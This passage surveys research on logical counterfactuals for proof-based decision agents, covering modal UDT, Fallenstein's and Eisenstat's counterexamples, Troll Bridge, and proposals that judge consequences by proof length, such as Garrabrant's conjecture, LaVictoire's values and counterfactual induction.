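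The post itself is about *escalating modal UDT*, which uses a stronger theory for each successive test: PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Its later tests can take into account that the earlier ones failed, because they use theories that prove the earlier theories consistent. If the agent makes far fewer than 100 tests, one might expect PA+100 to predict it, and one might expect the agent to choose the best action that is compatible with a correct prediction. Two worlds with actions α and β refute these conjectures:

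| World | α pays, if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β | α pays, otherwise | β pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The agent takes β in both worlds and gets 5. In the first world, PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes β, because some models of PA+100 contain a non-standard "proof" that PA+100 is inconsistent. In these models, the agent's first test, whether α provably yields 10, succeeds, so the agent takes α.

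In the second world, PA+100 predicts the agent correctly, but an agent that always takes α gets 10. Escalating modal UDT misses this because its first test uses too weak a theory. To prove that taking α yields 10, that theory would have to rule out that PA+100 proves the agent takes β, which requires the consistency of PA+100. The post suggests a predictor that uses PA plus all true statements that every number has some property a program can check. Consistency statements have this form, as do statements that a search for a proof finds nothing. But no program can list all the true statements of this form.

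Greater proving power can even hurt an agent. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, a variant of Newcomb's problem described by Gary Drescher, the agent can work out what the predictor does. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives an example in which the agent uses PA proofs of any length, and the predictor uses proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but only up to a certain length. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. Because the predictor halts, PA proves whether the box is full. If it is full, PA proves that two-boxing gets $1,001,000, and if it is empty, that two-boxing gets $1,000, so the agent two-boxes either way. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so the predictor finds a short proof that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty. If the two swap theories and search limits, the agent can no longer work out the prediction,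 but it can prove that the prediction will match its choice, so it one-boxes and gets the million. A comment on the post points out that in the first case the agent's theory doesn't prove the predictor's theory consistent, so two-boxing may be the right choice. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing yields nothing and doesn't prove that it yields a million.

### Another agent or another action

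Even where the optimality theorem applies, it compares modal UDT with other agents put in its place, rather than comparing the action modal UDT took with the other actions it could have taken.

When two copies of a program that cooperates play a Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 2. If we replace one copy with a program that defects, the replacement gets 3. But if the original program had defected, both copies would have defected and got 1 each. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls the first kind of change a *physical* counterfactual, which changes what one agent does but nothing causally separate from it, and the second a *logical* counterfactual, which changes the output of the agent's algorithm wherever it runs. Someone who can reprogram one copy just before the game should make it defect, while someone writing the program before it is copied should make it cooperate.

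In the evil problem for T, replacing T with an agent that does the opposite turns the bad outcome into the good one. But if T itself had done the opposite, B would have changed too, and T would still have got the bad outcome. So other agents outperform T, even though T had no better action available in the logical sense.

Skalse discusses the defence that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, which gives its followers $1,000, because they would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. But followers of a rival theory who take the opaque box and get $2,000 don't seem to be making a mistake either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory a person follows, and Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two groups of followers face different problems.

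An agent deciding what to do has to consider what would follow from its own actions. Modal UDT does this with logical counterfactuals, but the theorem uses physical ones to evaluate its performance. *Third-person counterfactuals* explains that Fallenstein, Soares and Easwaran discussed whether to compare an agent with different agents or to ask whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. They chose the first because it seemed easier to reason about, and proved their first optimality result soon afterwards. The post concedes that the second seems to be "what we really care about".

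## Wrong conditionals that no proof check detects

Judging whether an agent would have done better by acting differently requires evaluating actions it didn't take. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein distinguishes *third-person* counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what another agent should have done, from *first-person* counterfactuals, which an agent considers while making its own choice. An account of one kind suggests an account of the other, since an agent can judge itself as it would judge others, and an observer can apply an agent's own conditional to other agents. Modal UDT uses provable implication as its conditional, so the obvious experiment is to judge other agents by it too.

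### Judging other agents

Soares tried this in *A different angle on UDT*. His procedure, GlobalUDT, takes descriptions of an environment and an agent in it, and tries to return that agent's best available strategy. It searches as modal UDT does, but over the other agent's strategies instead of its own actions. An agent that runs GlobalUDT on its own source code is Slepnev's proof-based agent, and for that agent GlobalUDT always finds the best strategy.

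It can fail for other agents. Soares's example is a program that can output Hi, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and that always outputs Low. PA proves that the program outputs neither Hi nor Med, so it also proves that each of those outputs implies a payoff of 3. GlobalUDT returns whichever of the two it considers first. If that is Med, it recommends Med on the basis of a payoff of 3, although Med's payoff is 2.

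Modal UDT avoids this because it acts on the conditional it proves, which makes the "if" clause true. GlobalUDT's advice has no effect on a program that always outputs Low, so the "if" clause stays false and soundness doesn't guarantee that the "then" clause is true.

Soares says that GlobalUDT works for a proof-based agent because working out what that agent does requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. He adds that a GlobalUDT that searched for proofs in ZFC would give bad advice to a proof-based agent that uses PA. In the problem with left and right, even PA+1 is strong enough to cause this. If modal UDT considers left first, "the agent goes left" is equivalent to □⊥. PA+1 refutes □⊥, so it proves that if the agent goes left, it gets 2. A GlobalUDT that used PA+1 and considered left first would therefore advise the agent to go left, where it gets 1, although it already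 gets 2 by going right.

Intuitively, a good theory of counterfactuals should say that Hi is the best strategy for the program that always outputs Low. Soares doubts that this claim has a meaning until someone says what counts as an agent and how to find it in its environment. A comment on his post describes an environment containing two such programs, only one of which is the agent. Supposing that "the program that always outputs Low" outputs Hi could mean changing the agent, the other program or both. The payoff there is 3 if only the agent changes and 1 if both do, and there is no payoff if only the other program changes.

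### Checking for a refutation first

Fallenstein's repair of 2015 is to trust an implication only if its "if" clause passes a check. An action *leads to* an outcome if

- PA proves that if the agent takes the action, the outcome occurs, and
- PA does not prove that the agent doesn't take the action.

For an action to lead to an outcome, there must be at least one model of PA in which the agent takes the action, and the outcome must occur in all such models. An action leads to no outcome if the agent takes it in no model of PA, or if no single outcome occurs in every model where the agent takes it.

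One problem is that there are *too few counterfactuals*. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take an action, no model of PA has the agent taking it, so there is no model from which to read off what would follow. For the program that always outputs Low, this happens with Hi and Med, while Low leads to a payoff of 1. Fallenstein thinks it reasonable to have no answer here. In GL, a program with a constant output is just a sequence of ⊤s and ⊥s. The formulas for the world may also contain ⊤ and ⊥, and we can't tell from the formulas which of these stand for the agent's output and which would be there anyway.

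The other reason is that the counterfactuals are *ambiguous*, meaning that the agent takes the action in several models and the outcome differs between them. This happens in the last section's example, where the good outcome occurs if and only if the agent acts and PA is consistent. Modal UDT does badly there, but the problem is at least detectable, because the definition assigns no outcome to acting.

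Fallenstein calls an agent and its world *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. In that case, PA proves just one outcome for each action, and modal UDT takes an action that leads to the best of these outcomes. The result extends to cases where PA refutes some action but proves that some action gets the best outcome of all, as when modal UDT considers right before left.

Fallenstein calls this result "rather trivial", and it is, because its standard for judging modal UDT is the same conditional that modal UDT uses. Unless "leads to" means what it should, the result can't show that the agent chooses well.

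A comment on the post suggested allowing extra true axioms in both halves of the definition, since modal UDT sometimes needs them. Fallenstein replied that the axioms of PA+n are enough, which lets us define "leads to at level n". In the ambiguous example, PA+1 proves that acting gets the good outcome and doesn't refute acting, so acting leads to the good outcome at level 1. PA+3 refutes acting, so there are too few counterfactuals from level 3 on. Fallenstein also proposed an agent that searches in PA, then in PA+1 if PA proves no outcome for an action, and so on up to some limit.

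### Two problems that pass the check

Fallenstein soon found a problem in which every action leads to some outcome, but one of those outcomes seems wrong. Sam Eisenstat found another while refuting a conjecture about proof length, and gives a simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Both problems offer a safe action that always yields 5 and a risky action that yields 10 or 0.

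| Problem | The risky action pays 10 if | The risky action pays 0 if |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein's | PA does not prove that the agent won't take it | PA proves that the agent won't take it |
| Eisenstat's | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |

For anyone who trusts PA, the risky action is worth 10 in both problems. In Eisenstat's problem this is immediate. In Fallenstein's, an agent that takes the risky action gets 0 only if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, and a sound theory can't prove that. An agent that always takes the risky action gets 10 in both.

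Eisenstat's agent is simpler than modal UDT. It takes the risky action if PA proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes the safe one. It tests nothing else because the safe action obviously yields 5. Modal UDT makes the same choice as long as it uses PA and considers the risky action first. In both problems it takes the safe action, and PA proves that the risky action would have yielded 0.

### Why PA proves that the risky action pays 0

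Let A be "the agent takes the risky action", and let C be the condition for that action to pay 10. In Fallenstein's problem C is ¬□¬A, and in Eisenstat's it is ¬□⊥. Then PA proves each of the following:

1. A ↔ □(A → C), because the agent takes the risky action exactly if PA proves that it pays 10.
2. A ↔ □C, because the equation p ↔ □(p → q) has the solution □q.
3. □C ↔ □⊥. In both problems, C states that there is something PA doesn't prove, which implies that PA is consistent. So if PA proves C, it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA proves everything, including C.
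4. A ↔ □⊥, from steps 2 and 3.
5. A → ¬C, because an inconsistent PA proves both ⊥ and ¬A, which makes C false in either problem.

Step 1 is the code of Eisenstat's agent. Modal UDT might also take the risky action if it finds a proof that the action pays 5. But the risky action never pays 5, so such a proof would lead to a proof that the agent doesn't take it. That would make "if the agent takes the risky action, it gets 10" provable too, so the agent's test for a payoff of 10 would already have succeeded.

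By step 5, PA proves that the risky action yields 0. The check for a refutation finds nothing wrong, because PA can't refute A: ¬A is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. So the risky action leads to 0 and the safe action leads to 5. The agent and its world are fully informative, and modal UDT counts as having chosen optimally.

Eisenstat's problem lacks the warning sign found in the ambiguous example because it has a safe payoff of 5. In both, the risky choice succeeds exactly if PA is consistent. But in the ambiguous example, declining gets the same bad outcome as failing, so the agent tests whether acting gets the bad outcome before it settles for not acting. In some models where PA is consistent, this test succeeds and the agent acts, which makes the counterfactual ambiguous. In Eisenstat's problem, the agent finds the guaranteed 5 before it tests for a payoff of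 0, so it takes the risky action only in models where PA is inconsistent.

Modal UDT also does worse than a simple rival on evil problems, but there "leads to" matches the intuition that the agent would have got the bad outcome whatever it did. In Fallenstein's and Eisenstat's problems, the agent itself seems to have had a better action available.

### Stronger theories and the order of the tests

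Fallenstein claimed that modal UDT also fails on the first of these problems with theories stronger than PA, but also that the proof of failure covers only PA. These claims conflict, but each is right for one order in which the agent can run its tests.

Suppose that modal UDT searches for proofs in PA+1 and considers the risky action first, while the payoff in Fallenstein's problem still depends on what PA proves. If PA proved that the agent won't take the risky action, it would also prove that the agent's opening test fails, and so that there is something PA+1 doesn't prove. PA would then prove that PA+1 and PA are both consistent, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. PA+1 can carry out this argument and has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take the risky action. PA+1 therefore proves that the risky action pays 10. The opening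 test succeeds, so the agent takes the risky action and gets 10. The same reasoning works for PA+2 and all the later theories.

Now suppose that the agent considers the safe action first. It begins by testing whether PA+1 proves that the safe action pays 10. If PA+1 were inconsistent, this test would succeed and the agent would take the safe action. So PA proves that the agent takes the risky action only if PA+1 is consistent, which allows a Löbian argument:

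1. Assume that PA proves that the risky action pays 0, and that the agent takes it.
2. The agent takes the risky action only if PA+1 proves that it pays 10. PA+1 then proves two different payoffs for the action, so it refutes the action.
3. This means that PA proves "if PA is consistent, the agent doesn't take the risky action".
4. PA also proves that the agent takes the risky action only if PA+1, and therefore PA, is consistent. With step 3, this means that PA refutes the risky action outright.
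5. The risky action therefore pays 0.

So if PA proves that the risky action yields 0, then it does yield 0. PA can formalize this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the risky action yields 0, and the agent takes the safe action. Since the argument works for any PA+n, no theory in the series helps an agent that considers the safe action first.

The order also matters in Eisenstat's problem, but there it works the other way. Suppose that modal UDT uses PA and considers the safe action first. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would take the safe action, so PA proves that the agent takes the risky action only if PA is consistent. In that case it pays 10. The agent finds this proof and gets 10. The table shows what modal UDT gets in each problem:

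| Theory | Action considered first | Fallenstein's problem | Eisenstat's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Risky | 5 | 5 |
| PA | Safe | 5 | 10 |
| PA+1 | Risky | 10 | 10 |
| PA+1 | Safe | 5 | 10 |

The optimality theorem for fair problems explains why PA+1 succeeds in Eisenstat's problem, which is provably extensional because the agent's action occurs only outside □. Fallenstein suspected that the other problem is not provably extensional but did not try to prove it. Comparing two agents confirms the suspicion. One always takes the risky action, and the other takes it if and only if PA is consistent. In a model where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, both take the risky action, but PA refutes only the second agent's action, so only the second agent gets 0.

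Moving to PA+1 doesn't remove the difficulty, even for an agent that considers the risky action first. One can rewrite Fallenstein's problem so that the risky action yields 0 if PA+1 proves that the agent won't take it, or Eisenstat's so that the risky action yields 0 if PA+1 is inconsistent. The five-step derivation then works with PA+1 in place of PA, and the agent gets 5 again.

### Reasoning from the action back to its cause

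Eisenstat traces the wrong conditional to one step in the proof. His version of the argument starts by supposing, inside PA, that the agent takes the risky action and doesn't get 0. The world's code then implies that PA is consistent, and the agent's code implies that its search found a proof that the risky action pays 10. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA also proves that the agent takes the risky action, and therefore that the payoff is 10. But the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency. PA plus the supposition thus proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem PA plus the supposition is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the supposition, and so proves that the risky action pays 0.

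The argument goes from the action to the proof the agent must have found. This is valid logic, but Eisenstat calls it "causally backwards", because the search result causes the action. When we suppose that the agent had taken the risky action, we don't normally suppose that its search turned out differently as well. An intervention in a causal model would leave the search result unchanged. Eisenstat's example shows that provable implication doesn't hold the result fixed, and he says logic does not yet have a good counterpart to interventions.

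The effect of the search order supports his diagnosis. The code of the world in Eisenstat's problem doesn't mention the order in which the agent considers its actions. Yet PA proves that the risky action yields 0 if modal UDT considers it first, and 10 if modal UDT considers the safe action first. The order changes the reason the agent could have had for taking the risky action. Taking it is a sign that PA is inconsistent in the first case and consistent in the second.

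A small change to the agent removes the problem, which one could also see as a reason not to worry. Demski discusses this objection in *Troll Bridge*, about a later version of Eisenstat's example in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it and PA is inconsistent. He replies that it would still be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail, and that one can adapt the troll to the new agent. Fallenstein's problem supports his reply. Its payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent, and modal UDT with PA fails whichever action it considers first.

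Fallenstein blames the kind of model that the chicken rule, explicit or implicit, provides for actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose that PA can prove the payoff of every action, as with the $5 and $10 bills. Then the agent takes the worse action in a model only if the rule makes it do so, which means that in that model PA "proves" that the agent won't take the action. This does no harm with the two bills, because a $5 bill is worth $5 whatever the agent's reason for taking it. But in Fallenstein's problem, the payoff depends on exactly the feature that sets these models apart from the real world.

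### Whether the agent could be right

The agent's choice is easier to defend than its conditional. An agent that acts only on proofs has a proof that the safe action yields 5 but none that the risky action yields 10. Demski accepts a similar choice at the bridge as reasonable, but objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be uncertain. Eisenstat makes the same complaint about his own problem, saying he could understand a notion of counterfactual that gave some probability to 10 and some to 0, but not one that made 0 certain.

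Participants at the May 2015 workshop on decision theory discussed whether counterfactuals are relative to a state of knowledge. We know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so for us the risky action would pay 10. Someone who reasons only in PA doesn't know this, and might treat PA's consistency as dependent on the action. Eisenstat considered this reply to his example but had doubts about it. If PA can't prove the relevant facts, one would expect it to prove nothing about the risky action's payoff, rather than to prove that the payoff is 0.

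Greater knowledge doesn't lead to the intuitive answer either, at least not through provable implication. Suppose we use a theory stronger than PA to evaluate the agent that uses PA. The stronger theory still proves that the risky action yields 0. If it also proves that the action yields 10, then it proves that the agent doesn't take the action, so the action fails Fallenstein's check. PA+1 already proves this, because it refutes □⊥. Adding true axioms can therefore replace the answer 0 with no answer, but never with 10.

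Others think the agent's reasoning may be sound. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* puts it in everyday terms that make it sound like sensible caution and also fit Eisenstat's problem: if I take the risky action, I must have proved that it's a good idea, and therefore that my own theory is consistent. Only an inconsistent theory can prove that, so I'd better not take the action.

Demski answers with a chess example in which a player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so the sacrifice would fail. According to Demski, a player has to work out a move's consequences before judging whether it is foolish. Otherwise the player's only reason to avoid a move may be that it looks foolish, which it does only because the player avoids it.

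After further discussion, Demski conceded that if a player has an independent reason to think a move is typical of bad days, it makes sense to expect more mistakes after it. The reasoning is circular only if the player's whole reason for avoiding the move is those expected mistakes. He could imagine concluding that the agent that relies on proofs is reasoning sensibly rather than circularly, because it can't know that the risky action is safe and would take it only if something had gone wrong.

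Another commenter thinks the conditional is right for an observer and wrong for the agent. An observer who knows the source code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that the agent's theory is inconsistent and expect an explosion. An agent that is still deciding should consider only what its action would bring about. Fallenstein's "leads to" was meant to express what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but in these problems it gives the observer's prediction from evidence.

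The disagreement is about whether the agent controls the consistency of PA. One participant asks about a man who jumps off a roof exactly if he can (falsely) prove that it's wise to jump. It would be strange to say that he chooses whether he is insane by choosing whether to jump. Another participant defends the agent: if its source code implies that it won't do something, then by doing it the agent would make PA inconsistent, and anyone who dislikes this should give it a different theory. Demski doesn't find that kind of control absurd in itself, but he does find it absurd to be sure that the bridge will collapse when, in a sense, the only reason to think so is that one thinks so. He calls this question the crux, and reports that some defenders of proof-based agents consider the agent's view reasonable and the problem unfair.

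Proof-based agents do well in Newcomb's problem because they treat the output of a perfect predictor that runs their program as depending on their choice, even though that output is a mathematical fact. The consistency of PA is also a mathematical fact, so that alone doesn't show that an agent would be wrong to treat it the same way. The difference is that the predictor's output follows from what the agent does, while the consistency of PA helps to determine what the agent does. The formula □(A → U) can hold in either case and doesn't distinguish between them.

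## Proof length as a measure of consequence

The formula □(A → U) means that A → U has a proof of some length, but how long the proof is may also be informative. Suppose, falsely, that 52 × 63 = 3,126. Subtracting 63 gives 51 × 63 = 3,063, which looks like a real consequence of the supposition. PA can also derive from it that some map needs five colours, but only by working out that 52 × 63 is 3,276 and using the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Since everything follows from a false supposition, perhaps the real consequences are those with short proofs, while the absurd ones take longer to prove because the contradiction must be derived first.

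Designers of proof-based agents had already used proof length as a safety margin. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, an agent that finds a proof of length L keeps searching for about 10^L steps, long enough for the chicken rule to take effect if the proof was spurious. In May 2015, Scott Garrabrant went further and used proof length to test what counts as a consequence.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

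Garrabrant made his conjecture at the workshop where Galles and Pearl's axioms also came up:

Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

If an implication has no proof, its shortest proof counts as infinitely long. Most participants thought the conjecture couldn't be right, but they failed to find a counterexample and began to call it "the trolljecture". The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition. The supposition about 52 × 63 is so easy to refute that one can quickly prove from it both that some map needs five colours and that none does. Neither proof is much shorter than the other, so the conjecture doesn't apply.

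Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. He thought a definition of "legitimate counterfactual consequence" would solve many open problems, but he didn't have one, so he relied on examples. One example concerns 3SAT, a problem in logic that has a fast algorithm only if P = NP. P = NP is a legitimate consequence of "3SAT has a fast algorithm", and P ≠ NP is not, whichever of the two is true. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of two-boxing, even for someone who one-boxes.

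He could have made "much shorter" precise by requiring the longer proof to exceed some computable function of the shorter one's length. But if the conjecture claimed only that some such function exists, no single pair of sentences could refute it, because its defenders could always pick a faster-growing function. He instead suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until somebody found a counterexample.

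He also didn't say which formal system the proofs belong to. He was thinking of objections where PA has no proof of φ → ¬ψ but a stronger theory has a very short one, and that short proof is why we reject ψ as a consequence. He didn't want to count such cases as counterexamples.

### When the wrong implication has the shorter proof

In Eisenstat's problem, the risky action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The problem satisfies the conjecture's condition because PA proves that the risky action yields 0 and doesn't prove that it yields 10. The conjecture then implies that the agent would have got 0 and that PA would have been inconsistent.

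One could object that no proof in PA competes with the wrong one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers this with a version of the agent that searches only proofs of up to n symbols. PA now proves both implications:

- **The risky action pays 0.** The argument that runs backwards from the action to the search result still works. The bound n enters the proof only as a number, and writing a number down takes about log n digits, so the proof grows very slowly with n.
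- **The risky action pays 10.** PA can follow the agent's search to its end and see that it fails. The agent therefore doesn't take the risky action, and any payoff follows. No proof of this implication has n symbols or fewer. If one did, the agent would find it and take the risky action, and PA could verify this. Since PA also proves that the action pays 0, it would be inconsistent.

If n is a million, the correct implication takes more than a million symbols to prove, while the wrong one takes only a fixed argument with "1,000,000" written in a few places.

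Even so, both versions resemble the kind of objection Garrabrant wanted to exclude. In PA+1, we can prove in a few lines that the risky action yields 10, and we believe it because of that proof. The obvious response is to measure proof length in a stronger theory.

### A value between 0 and 1

Patrick LaVictoire developed this response with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell, and described it in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. Let S be a list of axioms, possibly inconsistent, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S. The value of φ is

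ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(φ) + d(¬φ))

If the shortest proof of φ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 900, then φ gets 900/1,000 = 0.9 and ¬φ gets 0.1. If S proves φ but not ¬φ, φ gets 1. If S proves neither, the formula gives no value, though one could take the limit over longer and longer searches, which would be 1/2. The formula matters most when S is inconsistent, because S then proves both φ and ¬φ, and only the length of their proofs distinguishes them.

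To find out what would follow if an agent took an action, one adds "the agent takes this action" to PA+n. The revived conjecture is that, for large enough n, the correct outcome is the one with a high value. LaVictoire restricted it to agents and worlds defined in GL, because some PA+n settles what each of these does. He intended it for judging other agents. GL can't define an agent that chooses by these values, and he made no claim about what such an agent would do.

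In Eisenstat's problem, the axioms are now those of PA, the consistency of PA, and "the agent takes the risky action". It follows from the world's code in a few lines that the payoff is 10. Proving that the payoff is 0 takes longer:

1. Prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.
2. Use it to show that if PA is consistent, the agent takes the safe action.
3. The agent takes the risky action, so PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

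The payoff of 10 therefore gets a value near 1, and the payoff of 0 gets a value near 0, unless there is a much shorter proof of 0, which LaVictoire couldn't rule out. He says the same reasoning gives the right answer in Fallenstein's problem, whereas Fallenstein's check for a refutation gives no answer in PA+1.

LaVictoire also showed that if the shortest contradiction from S has N symbols, every value lies between 1/(N+2) and (N+1)/(N+2), so when N is small, no value can be near 0 or 1. He thinks this may be an advantage. A mathematician can say a fair amount about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but very little about what it would be like if 1 + 1 were 3. Naive set theory doesn't fit this pattern, because mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently in it until they noticed Russell's paradox, which takes only a few lines to derive.

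A comment on the post proves that two payoffs can't both have values much above 2/3 if a short proof shows that they differ. Suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction takes 1,200 symbols. Proofs of the two payoffs together yield a contradiction, so at least one of those proofs takes about 600 symbols or more. That payoff's negation can be proved in at most about 1,200 symbols, because it follows from the contradiction. The payoff's value is therefore at most about 1,200/1,800, or 2/3.

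The values are not probabilities, however. The probability of φ is the sum of the probabilities of "φ and θ" and "φ and not θ". LaVictoire showed that the values come close to this when φ, θ or the negation of either has a proof much shorter than the shortest contradiction. Otherwise the rule seems to fail. Suppose again that the shortest contradiction takes 1,200 symbols, while φ takes 600 and θ takes 400 by unrelated routes:

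| Sentence | Length of its proof | Length of the proof of its negation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 600 | 1,200 | 0.67 |
| φ and θ | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.55 |
| φ and not θ | 1,200 | 400 | 0.25 |

The two parts add up to 0.80, which is more than the whole. LaVictoire wasn't certain that sentences with these lengths exist, or that they would harm the conjecture if they did.

### Eisenstat's second counterexample

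Eisenstat then found a problem in which the stronger axioms lead to the wrong answer. Let X be an arithmetical statement such that neither X nor its negation has a proof shorter than L symbols, even assuming that PA is sound. An agent chooses between action a, which pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action b, which pays 5. The agent takes a if it finds a PA proof, shorter than L symbols, that a pays 10. It finds none, because such a proof would settle X, so it takes b and gets 5.

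If X is false, the agent would have got 0 by taking a. But suppose that the axioms are those of PA, the soundness of PA, and "the agent takes a". Then:

1. By the agent's code, PA proves that if the agent takes a, it gets 10.
2. PA is sound, so if the agent takes a, it gets 10.
3. The agent takes a, so it gets 10.

This proof takes a few lines and works whether X is true, false or undecidable. A proof that the payoff is 0 would also prove ¬X, which should have no short proof. Eisenstat argues for this only informally, since one of the axioms is false and might allow a shorter proof, but he expects the proof of ¬X to have a length comparable to L. The payoff of 10 therefore gets a value near 1 even when X is false.

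Step 1 reasons from the action back to the search result, as the wrong proof did in Eisenstat's first problem. The additional axiom allowed a short proof of the correct payoff in that problem, but here it shortens the backward reasoning, because soundness lets us infer "X is true" from "the agent found a proof".

Eisenstat gave this example against a version of the conjecture that adds soundness to the axioms instead of consistency, but consistency is enough if X states that some search never succeeds. The agent's code makes it take a only if PA proves that a yields 10. PA can also prove that the agent takes a, so it proves X. If X were false, the search would succeed at some point and PA could prove that it does, so PA would also prove ¬X and be inconsistent. Strictly speaking, the revived conjecture covers only agents and worlds that GL can express, which excludes an agent with a length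 limit. LaVictoire nevertheless added a note to his post that the revived conjecture fails too.

In a discussion of *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat said there was "nothing deep" about his counterexample, because statements that are hard to evaluate are easy to generate. They exist even in propositional logic.

A commenter on LaVictoire's post at first thought 10 was the right answer, since an agent that takes a must have found a proof of X. The commenter then noticed that the same kind of inference had broken the original conjecture, but still considered proof length the best available candidate. An agent has to reason a short way back from its action to mathematical facts to recognise that a different program relying on the same facts will act as it does. Replacing every copy of the agent's code with a fixed action would miss that program. On this view, the difficulty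 is specifying how far back the reasoning may go.

Another commenter asked about the Agent Simulates Predictor problem. LaVictoire wasn't sure, but he thought that, supposing the agent one-boxes, a full box and an empty box would probably each get a value of about 1/2. Those values would give the agent no reason to one-box.

### Counterfactual induction

Counterfactual induction is a later attempt to use proof length to assign values that behave more like probabilities. It adapts logical induction, a method in which simulated traders bet on mathematical sentences and the market prices serve as probabilities. In logical induction, conditional probabilities are unreliable when the supposition's market price is close to zero, because traders can then manipulate them very cheaply. The inventor of counterfactual induction also thinks that people treat conditionals as basic. To predict how a shortage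 of Estonian timber would affect the price of pencils, we imagine the shortage and work out the price, without dividing one probability by another.

Let A be the supposition together with any other axioms. The value V(φ) depends on how much adding φ to A shortens the shortest proof of a contradiction. Suppose the shortest proof from A alone takes 1,000 symbols, and adding φ reduces this to 200. The first version of the definition gives φ the value 200/1,000 = 0.2. This doesn't work for a φ that has nothing to do with A. Adding either φ or ¬φ leaves the length at 1,000 symbols, so both get the value 1.

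The final definition therefore uses the ratio only as an upper limit, with a small adjustment to its denominator. V can be any function with values from 0 to 1 that meets these conditions:

- V(φ) is no higher than the limit.
- Sentences that propositional logic alone shows to be equivalent, given A, have the same value.
- V(φ) + V(¬φ) = 1.
- V(A) = 1.
- V(φ or ψ) is at most V(φ) + V(ψ).

When φ and ψ exclude each other, the last condition would be an equation for probabilities, but here it can be a strict inequality. Suppose that exactly one of four events will happen, and that every statement of the form "one of these events happens" gets the value 1/2, whether it lists one, two or three of them. These values satisfy the last three conditions. The values of the four statements that list three events add up to 2, but under any probability distribution their probabilities add up to 3. A market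 whose prices had to be probabilities would therefore overprice these statements, and traders could profit by betting against it.

The inventor could show that some V meets the first four conditions whenever propositional logic alone doesn't refute A. The inventor only hoped that some V also meets the fifth, and asked readers for counterexamples. The inventor planned to prove in a sequel that traders can't exploit the market.

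None of this shows that the consequences with short proofs are the correct ones, and Eisenstat's second problem causes the same trouble here. If A consists of PA's soundness, the necessary axioms of PA and "the agent takes a", refuting A should take a proof of about L symbols. Adding "the payoff is 0" to A gives a contradiction within a few lines, because A quickly implies a payoff of 10. The upper limit for a payoff of 0 is therefore close to 0, even when X is false.

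### Proposition graphs

Donald Hobson represents proofs as paths in a graph. Every well-formed sentence is a node, and an edge joins two sentences if a single rule of inference leads from one to the other. Each rule replaces a single premise with a logically equivalent sentence, so every edge runs both ways. A proof of φ is a path to φ from a trivially true sentence, and its length is the number of steps.

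The graph can represent a false supposition. In a consistent theory, no path leads from the true starting point to a refutable sentence. Supposing a refutable φ adds an edge from the starting point to φ. From φ, paths lead to all the other refutable sentences, and those nearest to φ follow from it most quickly.

*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* uses these graphs to imitate interventions in causal models. Changing just one sentence achieves nothing, because the same proofs can go through its double negation. So the method changes a whole set of sentences, chosen so that every proof of the condition passes through at least one of them. It works as follows:

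1. Choose such a set, with no unnecessary members, and decide for each member whether to keep it or replace it with its negation.
2. Block the inferences that originally led into the set.
3. Add the chosen versions as new starting points.
4. Count ψ as a consequence if the altered graph contains a path to ψ but none to ¬ψ.

Blocking those inferences should stop a reasoner from deriving the original sentence again and running into a contradiction. It matters that each rule has a single premise, because an inference with two premises could combine a sentence from before the cut with one from after it, and the two sides would no longer be separate.

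This defines consequences only for a given set and choice of negations. The author didn't know how to derive either from a single condition such as "the agent takes a", and suspected that the condition alone might not determine a unique answer. There are no theorems about the method. The author hoped it might explain why a logical inductor that has run for only a short time often gives intuitively correct answers about false suppositions. If the conclusion has a shorter proof from the condition than from the axioms, the inductor is likely to find that proof first.

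### Whether length depends on the proof system

Provability in PA doesn't depend on which of the usual systems of rules one uses, but proof length does. Adding a theorem to the axioms also changes proof lengths, although no new theorems become provable. A commenter on LaVictoire's post noted that mathematicians routinely reuse what they have proved. If the second incompleteness theorem is an axiom, the wrong proof in Eisenstat's first problem gets much shorter. Suppose the correct payoff has a proof of 100 symbols, and the extra axiom shortens the proof of its negation from 900 symbols to 150. The value of the correct payoff then falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

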